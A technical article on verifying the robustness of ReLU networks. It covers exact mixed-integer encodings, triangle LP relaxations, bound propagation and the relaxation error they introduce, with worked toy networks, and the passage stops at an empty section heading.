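# Linear programming relaxations of ReLU networks for robustness verification, and the error they introduce

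## The verification problem and its exact mixed-integer form

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove statements about all the outputs a trained network can produce on a given set of inputs. The most studied property is local robustness, where the verifier must show that no change to a correctly classified image, within stated limits, alters its label. Interest in such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, inputs that differ only slightly from an ordinary image but receive a different label. Testing a network against known attacks doesn't prove that it is robust, because a stronger attack may be found later. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) trace the demand for proofs to this contest between attackers and defenders.

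Most of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Its graph has two straight pieces, so a verifier can describe a ReLU network exactly with linear inequalities and variables that must be 0 or 1. Solving this exact problem often takes too long, so many verifiers relax it by letting those variables take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxed answer may understate the network's robustness, by an amount that depends on the network and on what the attacker may do. If the attacker may change only a few pixels, the exact problem needs a second set of 0-or-1 variables, and relaxing those can introduce further error.

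### Networks, margins and allowed inputs

A feed-forward ReLU network with $L$ layers takes an input $x$ and alternates two operations, a linear map and the ReLU:

$$z^{(1)} = x, \qquad \hat z^{(i+1)} = W^{(i)} z^{(i)} + b^{(i)}, \qquad z^{(i)} = \max(0, \hat z^{(i)}) \ \text{ for } 1 < i < L, \qquad f(x) = \hat z^{(L)}.$$

The matrices $W^{(i)}$ and vectors $b^{(i)}$ are the trained weights and biases. A letter with a hat is a neuron's value before the ReLU (its pre-activation), and the same letter without the hat is the value after it. The last layer has no ReLU, and its output $f(x)$ is a list of scores, one per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

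Let $y$ be the correct class and $j$ a rival. The margin is the difference of their scores, $m_j(x) = f_y(x) - f_j(x)$. If $X$ is the set of inputs that the attacker may produce, a positive minimum margin against every rival proves robustness:

$$\min_{x \in X} m_j(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } j \neq y.$$

For a classifier of handwritten digits this means nine minimisations per image, one for each wrong digit.

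Two choices of $X$ matter here. In a box, each pixel may change independently within its own interval, for example by at most 0.1 on a grey scale from 0 to 1. In an ℓ0-ball with budget $t$, at most $t$ pixels may change, but each may take any value in its permitted range. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, count a change to a colour pixel once, even if it alters all three channels. They note that the same set-up covers an attacker who replaces up to $t$ words of a sentence, provided the classifier embeds each word independently.

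Unlike a box, the ℓ0-ball is not convex, so the straight line between two allowed images can contain images that are not allowed. For example, if two images each differ from the original in five pixels, with no pixel in common, the image halfway between them has ten changed pixels and lies outside the ℓ0-ball with budget five. For images with $k$ pixels of $d$ channels each, the ℓ0-ball with budget $t$ is a union of $\binom{k}{t}$ flat pieces of dimension $t \cdot d$. Enclosing it in a box and giving that box to an ordinary verifier does not help. As Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out, the smallest such box is the entire input domain, and no working classifier gives every possible image the same label.

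A toy network shows that robustness can depend on which changes the attacker may make. The original image has two pixels, both 0, and each may be raised to at most 1. The network has one ReLU neuron with pre-activation $\hat z = x_1 + x_2 - 1$. The correct class has the constant score 0.4 and the only rival has the score $z = \max(0, \hat z)$, so the margin is $0.4 - z$. An attacker who may change both pixels can set them to 1, which makes $z = 1$ and the margin $-0.6$, so the network is not robust. If the attacker may change only one pixel, $x_1 + x_2$ never exceeds 1, so $z = 0$ and the network is robust, with a margin of 0.4 for every allowed input.

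### A yes/no variable for each undecided neuron

Before writing the exact problem, the verifier computes pre-activation bounds for each neuron, numbers $l$ and $u$ with $l \le \hat z \le u$ for every allowed input. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU does nothing and $z = \hat z$. If $u \le 0$, the output is always zero. Neurons of either sort are stable, and one linear equation describes each of them exactly. An unstable neuron has $l < 0 < u$, so its ReLU may be on or off depending on the input. For these neurons, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use one binary variable $a$ and four inequalities:

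$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le u \cdot a, \qquad z \le \hat z - l(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

Checking both values of $a$ shows that this encoding is exact. When $a = 0$, the neuron is off. The third inequality becomes $z \le 0$, which together with the first gives $z = 0$. The second then requires $\hat z \le 0$, and the fourth reduces to $\hat z \ge l$, which already holds. When $a = 1$, the fourth inequality becomes $z \le \hat z$, which together with the second gives $z = \hat z$. The first then requires $\hat z \ge 0$, and the third reduces to $\hat z \le u$. So the four inequalities admit exactly the points on the graph of the ReLU between $l$ and $u$. A problem of this kind, with linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers, is called a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP.

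The encoding requires finite bounds. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, observe that such bounds are guaranteed only when every input has a limited range, as in both the box and the ℓ0-ball. Any valid finite bounds make the encoding exact, but loose ones slow verification. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares the inequalities above with an older variant that replaces both $-l$ and $u$ with the larger of the two, $M$. Both versions have the same integer solutions. But when Tjeng and colleagues used $M$ in their verifier, on a small convolutional network for MNIST (a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits), the mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600, most of it spent computing the bounds. *SART* (2026) still uses $M$ to encode undetermined neurons.

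### A yes/no variable for each pixel

The same trick handles the budget. Write $x^0$ for the original image and $[\underline{x}_i, \overline{x}_i]$ for the permitted range of pixel $i$, and let the binary variable $s_i$ record whether the attacker touches that pixel:

$$x^0_i - s_i\,(x^0_i - \underline{x}_i) \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; x^0_i + s_i\,(\overline{x}_i - x^0_i), \qquad \sum_i s_i \le t, \qquad s_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

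If $s_i = 0$, both sides equal $x^0_i$ and the pixel cannot change; if $s_i = 1$, it can take any value in its range. In a colour image, a pixel's three channels share one $s_i$. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses the same device for an attacker who tampers with at most $n$ training samples. Each sample has a binary variable $s$ and may shift by $\varepsilon s$ in either direction, and the sum of these variables may not exceed $n$. Tjeng and colleagues require only that the set of allowed inputs be a union of polyhedra, and the ℓ0-ball is one, so some such encoding exists for pixels.

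The exact problem for one rival class is to minimise $m_j$ subject to the linear equations of the network, the four inequalities for each unstable neuron and the budget constraints. The binary variables $a$ specify which neurons are on, and the binary variables $s$ specify which pixels change. An MNIST image requires 784 variables $s$, however small the budget.

A verifier can treat the two families differently. If it lets each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, the ReLU constraints become the triangle relaxation. If it does the same for each $s_i$, the ℓ0-ball is replaced by its convex hull, which includes images in which many pixels change a little. It can also keep the pixel choices exact by solving one box problem for each set of $t$ pixels, with all other pixels held constant. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) describes this reduction.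 *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) first tries to settle many pixel sets at once with bounds that are quick to compute. It then applies the reduction to the sets of $t$ pixels it cannot settle otherwise, using a MILP solver. Only the neuron variables remain in these MILPs.

### Why exact solving is hard

Fixing every binary variable leaves an ordinary linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. However, there are up to $2^n$ ways to fix the variables, because each of the $n$ unstable neurons can be on or off. For pixels, Deng and colleagues count about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ ways to choose five from a 28 × 28 image. A verifier that settled a thousand of these sets per second would need about 77 years for one image.

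Even a cleverer method almost certainly cannot avoid the enumeration in the worst case. Searching for a counterexample, meaning an allowed input whose output meets a given linear condition, is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Guy Katz and colleagues proposed this result in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof and repaired them. To show that a counterexample is quick to check, Katz and colleagues had guessed the input itself, without ruling out that it might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU and solve the linear program that remains. If that program has an optimal solution, it has one of manageable length, which closes this gap. Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, since the problem takes only polynomial time when that number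 is bounded.

The proof of NP-hardness translates logical formulas into networks, so that an input with the required output exists exactly when the formula can be true. The problem remains hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. The hardness disappears without ReLUs, because *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that the problem becomes a linear program when every activation is the identity function. Proving robustness means showing that a property holds for every input, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies this complementary problem as coNP-complete, even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide.

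The pixel budget alone does not make the problem hard. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied whether flipping at most $k$ binary inputs can change a model's decision. In a perceptron, which has no hidden layer, each input's effect on the score is independent of the others, so it is enough to rank the inputs by how much a flip would push the score towards the other class, flip the top $k$ of those that help, and check the decision. For a ReLU network, where hidden neurons make the effect of changing one input depend on which others have changed, the same question is NP-complete.

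Approximating the answer with a guarantee is also hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied the smallest ℓ1 change to the input (the sum of the absolute changes) that flips the label. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ of the true value, where $n$ is the number of neurons. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), brute-force enumeration is also close to the best possible in how its running time grows with the number of inputs. This growth matters more for a box around an MNIST digit, which has 784 free inputs, than for an ℓ0 problem with its five pixels already chosen, which has five. The individual ℓ0 problems are therefore small in this respect, and the difficulty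 comes from how many of them there are.

These are worst-case results, and real networks can be much easier to verify. The difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons rather than the total number. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs, verifying both against changes of at most 0.1 per pixel. The one trained to minimise a bound from a linear program had an average of 121 unstable neurons per image, and exact verification took 3.5 seconds. The one trained on adversarial examples had an average of 546 and took 136 seconds.

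Few-pixel attacks may remove this advantage. In another test on the first network, Tjeng and colleagues computed the neuron bounds over all valid images and imposed the limit of 0.1 only afterwards, which raised the mean time for the main MILP from 0.08 to 56 seconds. A verifier that computes bounds over the box enclosing an ℓ0-ball has the same problem, because that box is the set of all valid images. The toy network's neuron is unstable over the full box, where its bounds are $-1$ and $1$, but it needs no binary variable over the ℓ0-ball with budget one, where its true bounds are $-1$ and $0$.

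### What a failed proof means

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every robust one. Solving the MILP to optimality achieves both, because a positive minimum proves robustness and an input that attains a negative minimum is a counterexample. Deng and colleagues prove that their few-pixel verifier is sound and complete, assuming the underlying MILP solver is too.

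That definition assumes enough time. Tjeng and colleagues remark that, under a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some inputs undecided, though a longer limit will settle more. The leading tools combine relaxation with branch and bound, which splits a problem they could not prove into smaller cases and bounds each separately. The winner of the 2025 international verification competition works this way, according to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), whose method it includes.

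An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the minimum margin. If the bound is positive, so is the true minimum, and the network is proven robust however loose the bound is. If the bound is zero or negative, either the network is not robust or the bound is too loose, and we can't tell which from the bound alone. Zhou and colleagues call such a case "unknown". In the toy network, suppose the budget is one pixel, the loose bounds are $-1$ and $1$, and $a$ can be a fraction. Setting one pixel to 1 gives $\hat z = 0$, so the real neuron outputs 0, but with $a = 0.5$ the four inequalities allow $z = 0.5$. The relaxed minimum is $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, so the proof fails even though the network is robust. The relaxation error, the true minimum minus the relaxed one, is 0.5.

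Tjeng and colleagues found the same thing on a real network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, allowing changes of at most 0.1 per pixel. A strong attack produced misclassified images for 9.03% of the MNIST test set, while the best previous incomplete verifier could not certify 15.41%. Exact solving showed that 9.74% could be misclassified within the allowed changes, so more than a third of the images that the earlier verifier could not certify were robust.

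## How the ReLU constraints become a linear program

In the toy network, setting $a = 0.5$ let a neuron output 0.5 when its true output was 0. The same thing can happen at any unstable neuron once $a$ may be a fraction. Removing $a$ from the inequalities is the easiest way to see how the size of the error depends on the bounds $l$ and $u$.

### The triangle and its error

Let $a$ be any number from 0 to 1. The inequality $z \le u \cdot a$ then means that $a$ is at least $z/u$, and $z \le \hat z - l(1-a)$ means that $a$ is at most $1 - (z - \hat z)/(-l)$. Since $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge \hat z$, the lower limit is never below 0 and the upper limit is never above 1. A suitable $a$ therefore exists exactly when the lower limit does not exceed the upper one:

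$$\frac{z}{u} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{z-\hat z}{-l}.$$

Multiplying both sides by the positive number $-lu$ and collecting the terms in $z$ gives one upper limit on $z$. With the two inequalities that never involved $a$, it forms the triangle relaxation:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - l)}{u-l}.$$

In a plot of $z$ against $\hat z$, this region is a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Its upper edge is the chord joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, because any such region must contain all three corners and therefore the whole triangle.

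Ehlers (2017) introduced these inequalities in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* as part of Planet, a complete verifier. Planet uses them to rule out many on/off combinations at once before searching through the rest. According to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the inequalities are tighter than the relaxation in Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues.

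The relaxed neuron can output more than the real one but never less, because $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge \hat z$ still hold. For a given $\hat z$, the largest possible error is the vertical distance from the chord down to the ReLU. When $\hat z \le 0$, that distance is $u(\hat z - l)/(u-l)$, which grows as $\hat z$ rises towards 0. When $\hat z \ge 0$, it is $-l(u - \hat z)/(u-l)$, which shrinks as $\hat z$ rises further. The greatest error therefore occurs at $\hat z = 0$, where the ReLU bends:

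$$h = \frac{-lu}{u-l}.$$

For the toy network, with $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, this gives the 0.5 found earlier. A vertical line at $\hat z = 0$ cuts the triangle into two smaller ones that share a side of length $h$ and have a combined width of $u - l$, so the area of the whole triangle is $h(u-l)/2 = |l|u/2$.

Ranking neurons by triangle area can give a different order from ranking them by greatest error. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron with bounds $[-2, 18]$ and one with bounds $[-4, 4]$. The first has the larger triangle, with an area of 18 against 8, but its greatest error is smaller, at 1.8 against 2. The actual error also depends on where the pre-activation lies. In the paper's example, the wide neuron has $\hat z = 8$, where its error is 1, while the narrow one has $\hat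 z = 0$ and the full error of 2. For a given width $u - l$, the greatest error is largest when 0 is in the middle of the interval, where it equals a quarter of the width.

The older encoding replaces both $-l$ and $u$ with the larger of the two, $M$, so the same elimination gives the looser bound $z \le (\hat z + M)/2$. For the bounds $[-2, 18]$, the error at $\hat z = 0$ rises from 1.8 to 9.

### The program for a whole network

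Replacing every unstable ReLU by its triangle turns the exact problem of the previous section into a linear program (LP). Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, write it out in full for a box. In the notation used here, with correct class $y$ and rival $j$, it is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \hat z^{(L)}_y - \hat z^{(L)}_j \\
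\text{subject to}\quad & x^0 - \varepsilon \le z^{(1)} \le x^0 + \varepsilon, \\
& \hat z^{(i+1)} = W^{(i)} z^{(i)} + b^{(i)} && \text{for every layer}, \\
& z = 0 && \text{for neurons with } u \le 0, \\
& z = \hat z && \text{for neurons with } l \ge 0, \\
& z \ge 0,\;\; z \ge \hat z,\;\; (u-l)\,z \le u(\hat z - l) && \text{for neurons with } l < 0 < u.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed change to any pixel. For every allowed image, the values the network computes satisfy all of these constraints. The LP therefore minimises the margin over a set that includes all of these values, so its minimum cannot exceed the true minimum.

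A network with two inputs shows how the error arises. Call it network A. Each input may lie anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, and

$$\hat z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad \hat z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad f = z_1 + z_2.$$

The true maximum of $f$ is 2. If both neurons are on, then $f = 2x_1$. If only one is on, then $f = x_1 + |x_2|$, and if neither is on, $f = 0$. None of these can exceed 2.

In the LP, both neurons have the bounds $[-2, 2]$, so each chord is $z \le \hat z/2 + 1$. Adding the two chords gives

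$$f \;\le\; \frac{\hat z_1 + \hat z_2}{2} + 2 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3,$$

and the LP does reach 3. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, for example, both pre-activations are 1 and both real outputs are 1, but the triangles allow 1.5 each. Now suppose that $f$ is the rival's score and that the correct class has the constant score 2.5. The true minimum margin is 0.5, so the network is robust. The LP gives $-0.5$ and proves nothing. Its relaxation error is 1.

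This error occurs even though each triangle is as small as it can be. The inequality $f \le 2$ holds because the two neurons share the same inputs, but the separate triangles do not imply it. In principle, a verifier could get the exact answer by using the smallest convex region for the whole network. But as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out, producing that region is no easier than the original verification problem. Most relaxations therefore treat simpler pieces of the network, such as single neurons.

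### Where the bounds come from

The program above needs known numbers for $l$ and $u$, because they are coefficients in the triangle constraints and an LP's coefficients cannot be variables. These bounds must also be valid for every allowed input, or the triangle could cut off values that the real network produces, which would invalidate the proof. Loose bounds are safe, but they make the triangles larger. According to Wong and Kolter, this gives too much freedom to the attacker, who can then use values in later layers that no actual input produces.

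In the first hidden layer the bounds are easy to compute exactly, because each pre-activation is a linear function of the input. For weights $w$ and bias $b$, the extremes over the box are

$$w^\top x^0 + b \pm \varepsilon \|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the next layer, each pre-activation depends on the outputs of the first layer's ReLUs. Bounding it requires some relaxation of those ReLUs, and that relaxation depends on the first layer's bounds. The verifier therefore has to work forwards, finishing one layer before it starts the next.

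The cheapest method is interval arithmetic. It carries only the two numbers $l$ and $u$ for each neuron. If the outputs of layer $i$ lie between the vectors $p$ and $q$, the pre-activations of the next layer lie between

$$W^+ p + W^- q + b \quad \text{and} \quad W^+ q + W^- p + b,$$

where $W^+$ keeps the positive entries of the weight matrix and $W^-$ keeps the negative ones. The ReLU then turns any negative limit into zero. In their survey, Li and colleagues put the cost at four matrix-vector products per layer, about the same order as running the network. The method scales to large ImageNet models, though its bounds for them are too loose to be useful.

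The looseness comes from treating every neuron as if it varied independently. In network A, $z_1$ and $z_2$ can each reach 2, so interval arithmetic, which ignores their shared dependence on $x_2$, gives $f$ an upper bound of 4. But they cannot both reach 2 at once, because $z_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$.

Training a network specifically for interval bounds can compensate for this weakness. Gowal and colleagues, cited in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), used this approach to reach the best verified accuracy of the time. Interval bounds usually prove very little about networks trained without that aim.

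Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared inputs. For each unstable neuron it uses one straight line above the ReLU and one below:

$$\alpha \hat z \;\le\; z \;\le\; \frac{u(\hat z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on some later pre-activation, which is a weighted sum of these outputs. It replaces each $z$ with a positive weight by the lower line and each $z$ with a negative weight by the upper line. The result is a linear function of the previous layer's pre-activations. The verifier rewrites those as weighted sums of the layer before, collects terms, and repeats the replacement until only the inputs remain. It ends with a function $A^\top x + c$ that lies below the pre-activation for every allowed input. The minimum of that function over the box is

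$$A^\top x^0 - \varepsilon \|A\|_1 + c.$$

An upper bound works the same way with the two lines exchanged.

In network A, the upper bound on $f$ uses both chords and simplifies to $x_1 + 2$, as derived above. The two terms in $x_2$ cancel before the verifier applies the limits of the box, so the bound is 3 rather than 4. Obtaining this cancellation takes extra time because each layer's bounds require a new pass back to the input. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) states that the run time grows with the square of the number of layers.

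The method that needs the most computation solves two linear programs for each neuron, one to minimise its pre-activation and one to maximise it, using the constraints for all earlier layers. Ehlers starts with interval bounds for the whole network, builds an LP from them, and then minimises and maximises each neuron's value in turn. The new bounds give smaller triangles and therefore a tighter LP, and the process can be repeated.

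Ehlers also adds the negation of the property to the constraints. Because he is looking for a counterexample, the bounds can exclude values that occur only at inputs that satisfy the property. This sometimes proves the property before the search begins. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives a small example in which Planet computes interval bounds, tightens them with an LP solver, and proves the property without trying any on/off combination of ReLUs.

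Computing all bounds with LPs, layer by layer, is too slow for larger networks. According to Li and colleagues' survey, a single image can take several hours to several days on a typical network for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs). Since every method gives valid bounds, a verifier can use several methods and keep the highest $l$ and the lowest $u$.

### Choosing the lower slope

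In linear bound propagation, the chord is the tightest upper line, because any straight line that is on or above the ReLU at both $l$ and $u$ is also on or above the chord between them. The lower line $z \ge \alpha \hat z$ is valid for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, because it is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower inequalities, $z \ge 0$ with weight $1 - \alpha$ and $z \ge \hat z$ with weight $\alpha$.

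Fast-Lin (Weng and colleagues, 2018) sets $\alpha = u/(u-l)$, which makes the lower line parallel to the chord, so the same matrices give both the upper and lower bounds. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), lets the two lines have different slopes and chooses them separately for each neuron. It certified input changes up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did and took about a minute on one processor core for a network of over 10,000 neurons. The survey by Li and colleagues groups DeepPoly with these two methods because DeepPoly also replaces the triangle's two lower edges with a single line.

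Kern and colleagues observe that most methods with a fixed rule choose the lines that enclose the least area. For a ReLU that rule is simple. The area between the chord and the line $\alpha \hat z$ is

$$\frac{u(u-l)}{2} - \alpha\,\frac{u^2 - l^2}{2},$$

so the best slope is 1 when $u > -l$ and 0 when $u < -l$. The rule treats each neuron separately, however, and the smallest area at each neuron need not produce the best bound on the margin.

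Network A shows why. Both of its neurons have $u = -l = 2$, so every slope encloses the same area and the rule gives no guidance. Yet the slope matters for the lower bound on $f$. With the slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$,

$$f \;\ge\; \alpha_1(x_1 + x_2) + \alpha_2(x_1 - x_2),$$

and the minimum of the right-hand side over the box is $-2\max(\alpha_1, \alpha_2)$. Setting both slopes to 0 gives a bound of 0, which is the true minimum. Fast-Lin's slope of ½ gives $-1$, and a slope of 1 gives $-2$.

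The order is reversed for another output of the same network, $f - 2x_1$, whose true minimum is also 0. Slopes of 1 now give the exact minimum, slopes of ½ again give $-1$, and slopes of 0 give $-2$. No rule that depends only on $l$ and $u$ can give the exact minimum for both outputs.

Recent verifiers therefore use gradient steps to tune all the slopes $\alpha$ and improve the final bound, keeping each value between 0 and 1. Kern and colleagues name α-CROWN as a leading example. Every choice of slopes in this range gives a valid bound, so tuning cannot make the result unsound, and the verifier can stop after any step and keep the best bound so far.

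### Why propagation gives valid bounds without a solver

Linear bound propagation can also be derived from linear programming duality. Every minimisation LP has a dual, which is a maximisation LP whose variables are multipliers, one for each constraint of the original problem. Multiplying the constraints by these multipliers and adding them up gives an inequality that every feasible point of the original problem must satisfy. Any feasible choice of multipliers therefore gives a lower bound on the minimum, and the best choice gives the minimum exactly.

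The derivation of $f \le 3$ in network A was a proof of this sort. It added the two chord inequalities and the limit $x_1 \le 1$, each with multiplier 1, and needed no solver. Interval arithmetic also gives a proof of this sort, but with worse multipliers, because it bounds the $x_2$ terms separately instead of letting them cancel.

The dual has a practical advantage for verification because a dual method that stops early still gives a valid lower bound on the LP's minimum margin. If a solver for the original problem stops early, it returns a feasible point whose margin may be higher than that minimum, so a positive margin there does not certify robustness.

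Wong and Kolter worked out the dual of the full program and found that it has the structure of a network run backwards, much like the backpropagation pass used in training. Let $c$ be the vector with 1 for the correct class, $-1$ for the rival and 0 elsewhere. The backward pass begins with $\nu^{(L)} = -c$ and multiplies by the transposed weights, $\hat\nu^{(i)} = W^{(i)\top} \nu^{(i+1)}$. A neuron that is always off gets $\nu = 0$, and one that is always on gets $\nu = \hat\nu$. For an unstable neuron,

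$$\nu = \frac{u}{u-l}\,[\hat\nu]_+ - \alpha\,[\hat\nu]_-, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

where $[\hat\nu]_+$ is the positive part of $\hat\nu$ and $[\hat\nu]_-$ is the size of its negative part. The bound on the margin is then

$$J = -\sum_{i=1}^{L-1} b^{(i)\top}\nu^{(i+1)} \;-\; (x^0)^\top \hat\nu^{(1)} \;-\; \varepsilon\,\|\hat\nu^{(1)}\|_1 \;+\; \sum_{\text{unstable}} l\,[\nu]_+ .$$

These are the steps of linear bound propagation with the signs reversed. A neuron whose output lowers the margin has a positive $\hat\nu$ and uses the slope of the chord, while a neuron whose output raises it uses the lower slope $\alpha$. The first two terms of $J$ are a linear estimate of the margin at the original image, and the third term subtracts the worst change within the box.

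The triangle's greatest error, the $h$ derived above, enters through the last term. For a neuron with positive $\hat\nu$, $l\nu$ equals $-h\hat\nu$ because $h$ is also the height of the chord at $\hat z = 0$. Each unstable neuron that lowers the margin therefore lowers the bound by its greatest error times its weight $\hat\nu$. In network A, the two chords contribute 2 to the upper bound of 3, and the box contributes 1.

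Wong and Kolter fixed $\alpha$ at $u/(u-l)$ instead of tuning it. This choice makes the backward pass linear, and they report that the resulting bound is reasonably tight in practice. Weng and colleagues derived Fast-Lin without duality, and note that it computes layer bounds by the same procedure as Wong and Kolter's method. Wong and Kolter used their method to train networks as well as to verify them. One convolutional classifier for MNIST had a provable error below 5.8% when each pixel could change by at most 0.1. They judged ImageNet out of reach because the method must carry a separate set of values through the network for every input dimension and every unstable neuron.

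Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, start from the exact problem and attach multipliers to the equations that link the layers. They prove that any values of these multipliers give a valid bound, and that for ReLU networks the best values give the same answer as Ehlers's LP. Their problem has more variables than Wong and Kolter's, but it is convex and leaves the multipliers unconstrained. The bound in the backward-network form is not concave in $\alpha$, so gradient steps may settle on suboptimal slopes.

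### When propagation and the LP agree

Kern and colleagues state that, under mild conditions, linear bound propagation with fixed slopes gives the same answer as a simpler LP in which each unstable neuron has one upper and one lower line. With the best slopes, propagation matches the triangle LP, because Wong and Kolter's dual includes every slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Both statements assume that the two methods use the same pre-activation bounds. Propagation with better bounds can give a tighter result than an LP built on worse ones.

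Weng and colleagues measured how much Fast-Lin loses by fixing its slopes. They computed the largest change per pixel that each method could certify, averaged over 100 MNIST images. On a small network with three layers of 20 neurons, Fast-Lin certified 0.0229, and computing every layer's bounds with LPs raised this to 0.0246. On a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, Fast-Lin certified 0.0308 in 0.16 seconds, while an LP-based method certified 0.0339 in about 21 seconds. They found it computationally infeasible to run the full layer-by-layer LP on a network of that size.

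How close Fast-Lin comes to the full LP can depend on the input set. On the small three-layer network, Fast-Lin fell 34% short of the full LP when Weng and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to the input, compared with 7% when they used a box.

### A needless relaxation in the next layer

Loose bounds in one layer can create errors in the next that need not have existed. Extend network A with a third neuron whose pre-activation is

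$$\hat z_3 = 2.5 - f.$$

Since $f$ lies between 0 and 2, the true range of $\hat z_3$ is $[0.5, 2.5]$. The neuron is always on, so $z_3 = \hat z_3$ and it needs no triangle. However, the LP relaxation allows $f = 3$, so a verifier that bounds $\hat z_3$ by solving LPs gets a lower bound of $-0.5$. The verifier therefore treats the neuron as unstable and replaces its ReLU with a triangle whose maximum error is $0.5 \times 2.5 / 3 \approx 0.42$. With interval arithmetic, the lower bound is $-1.5$ and the maximum error is $1.5 \times 2.5 / 4 \approx 0.94$.

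To see the effect on an output, let the network compute $g = f + z_3$. In the real network $g$ is always 2.5. If the verifier knows the true range, it writes $z_3 = 2.5 - f$ and the LP also gives exactly 2.5, even though the triangles of the first two neurons are as loose as before. Their errors cancel because $f$ enters $g$ twice with opposite signs. A triangle for the third neuron breaks the cancellation:

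| Source of the bounds on $\hat z_3$ | Range of $\hat z_3$ | Greatest error of the third neuron | Largest $g$ in the LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [0.5, 2.5] | 0 | 2.5 |
| Two LPs | [−0.5, 2.5] | 0.42 | 3 |
| Linear bound propagation, $\alpha = 0$ | [−0.5, 2.5] | 0.42 | 3 |
| Linear bound propagation, $\alpha = ½$ | [−0.5, 3.5] | 0.44 | 3 |
| Interval arithmetic | [−1.5, 2.5] | 0.94 | 3.625 |

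Every row uses the same exact bounds for the first two neurons and solves the final LP to optimality, so the differences in the last column come entirely from the bounds on one neuron. Solving the final LP exactly does not remove the error from loose bounds used to build it, and in a deeper network that error would also loosen the next layer's bounds.

### What current verifiers use

Kern and colleagues report that modern verifiers do not rely on standard LP solvers. According to Li, Song and Li, this is because most LP solvers run on ordinary processors, while bound propagation consists of matrix operations that a graphics card (GPU) can carry out for thousands of branch-and-bound subproblems at once. Each subproblem fixes some unstable neurons on or off.

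Zhou and colleagues compared two solvers on a related task, tightening bounds inside the α,β-CROWN verifier with extra linear constraints. The commercial solver Gurobi, stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds per round. A dual method that adjusts one multiplier at a time on a GPU took 0.0028 seconds, with similar accuracy.

According to Zhou and colleagues, even existing implementations of these verifiers compute the hidden layers' bounds only once, at the start, for example with α-CROWN, and afterwards tune only the bound at the final layer. Hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so tuning every neuron's bounds again for each subproblem would take more time than it saves. A neuron that looked unstable at the start, like the third neuron of network A, therefore keeps its triangle relaxation until the verifier splits it.

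Zhou and colleagues try to recover some of this loss with little computation. Their method uses the extra constraints to shrink the input box and then re-evaluates the stored linear functions over the smaller box, without a new pass through the network. For one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full new pass can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while re-evaluation takes 0.3 seconds.

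## What proofs show about the size of the error

For network A, the linear program (LP) gave a maximum of 3 for $f$, but the true maximum was 2. Calculating this error of 1 required the exact maximum, which is usually infeasible to compute for a large network. Some theorems bound the error without the exact maximum, using quantities that the verifier already has, such as the weights and the pre-activation bounds. Others identify cases in which the error must be zero, or functions for which every network has a nonzero error.

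### An upper limit for one hidden layer

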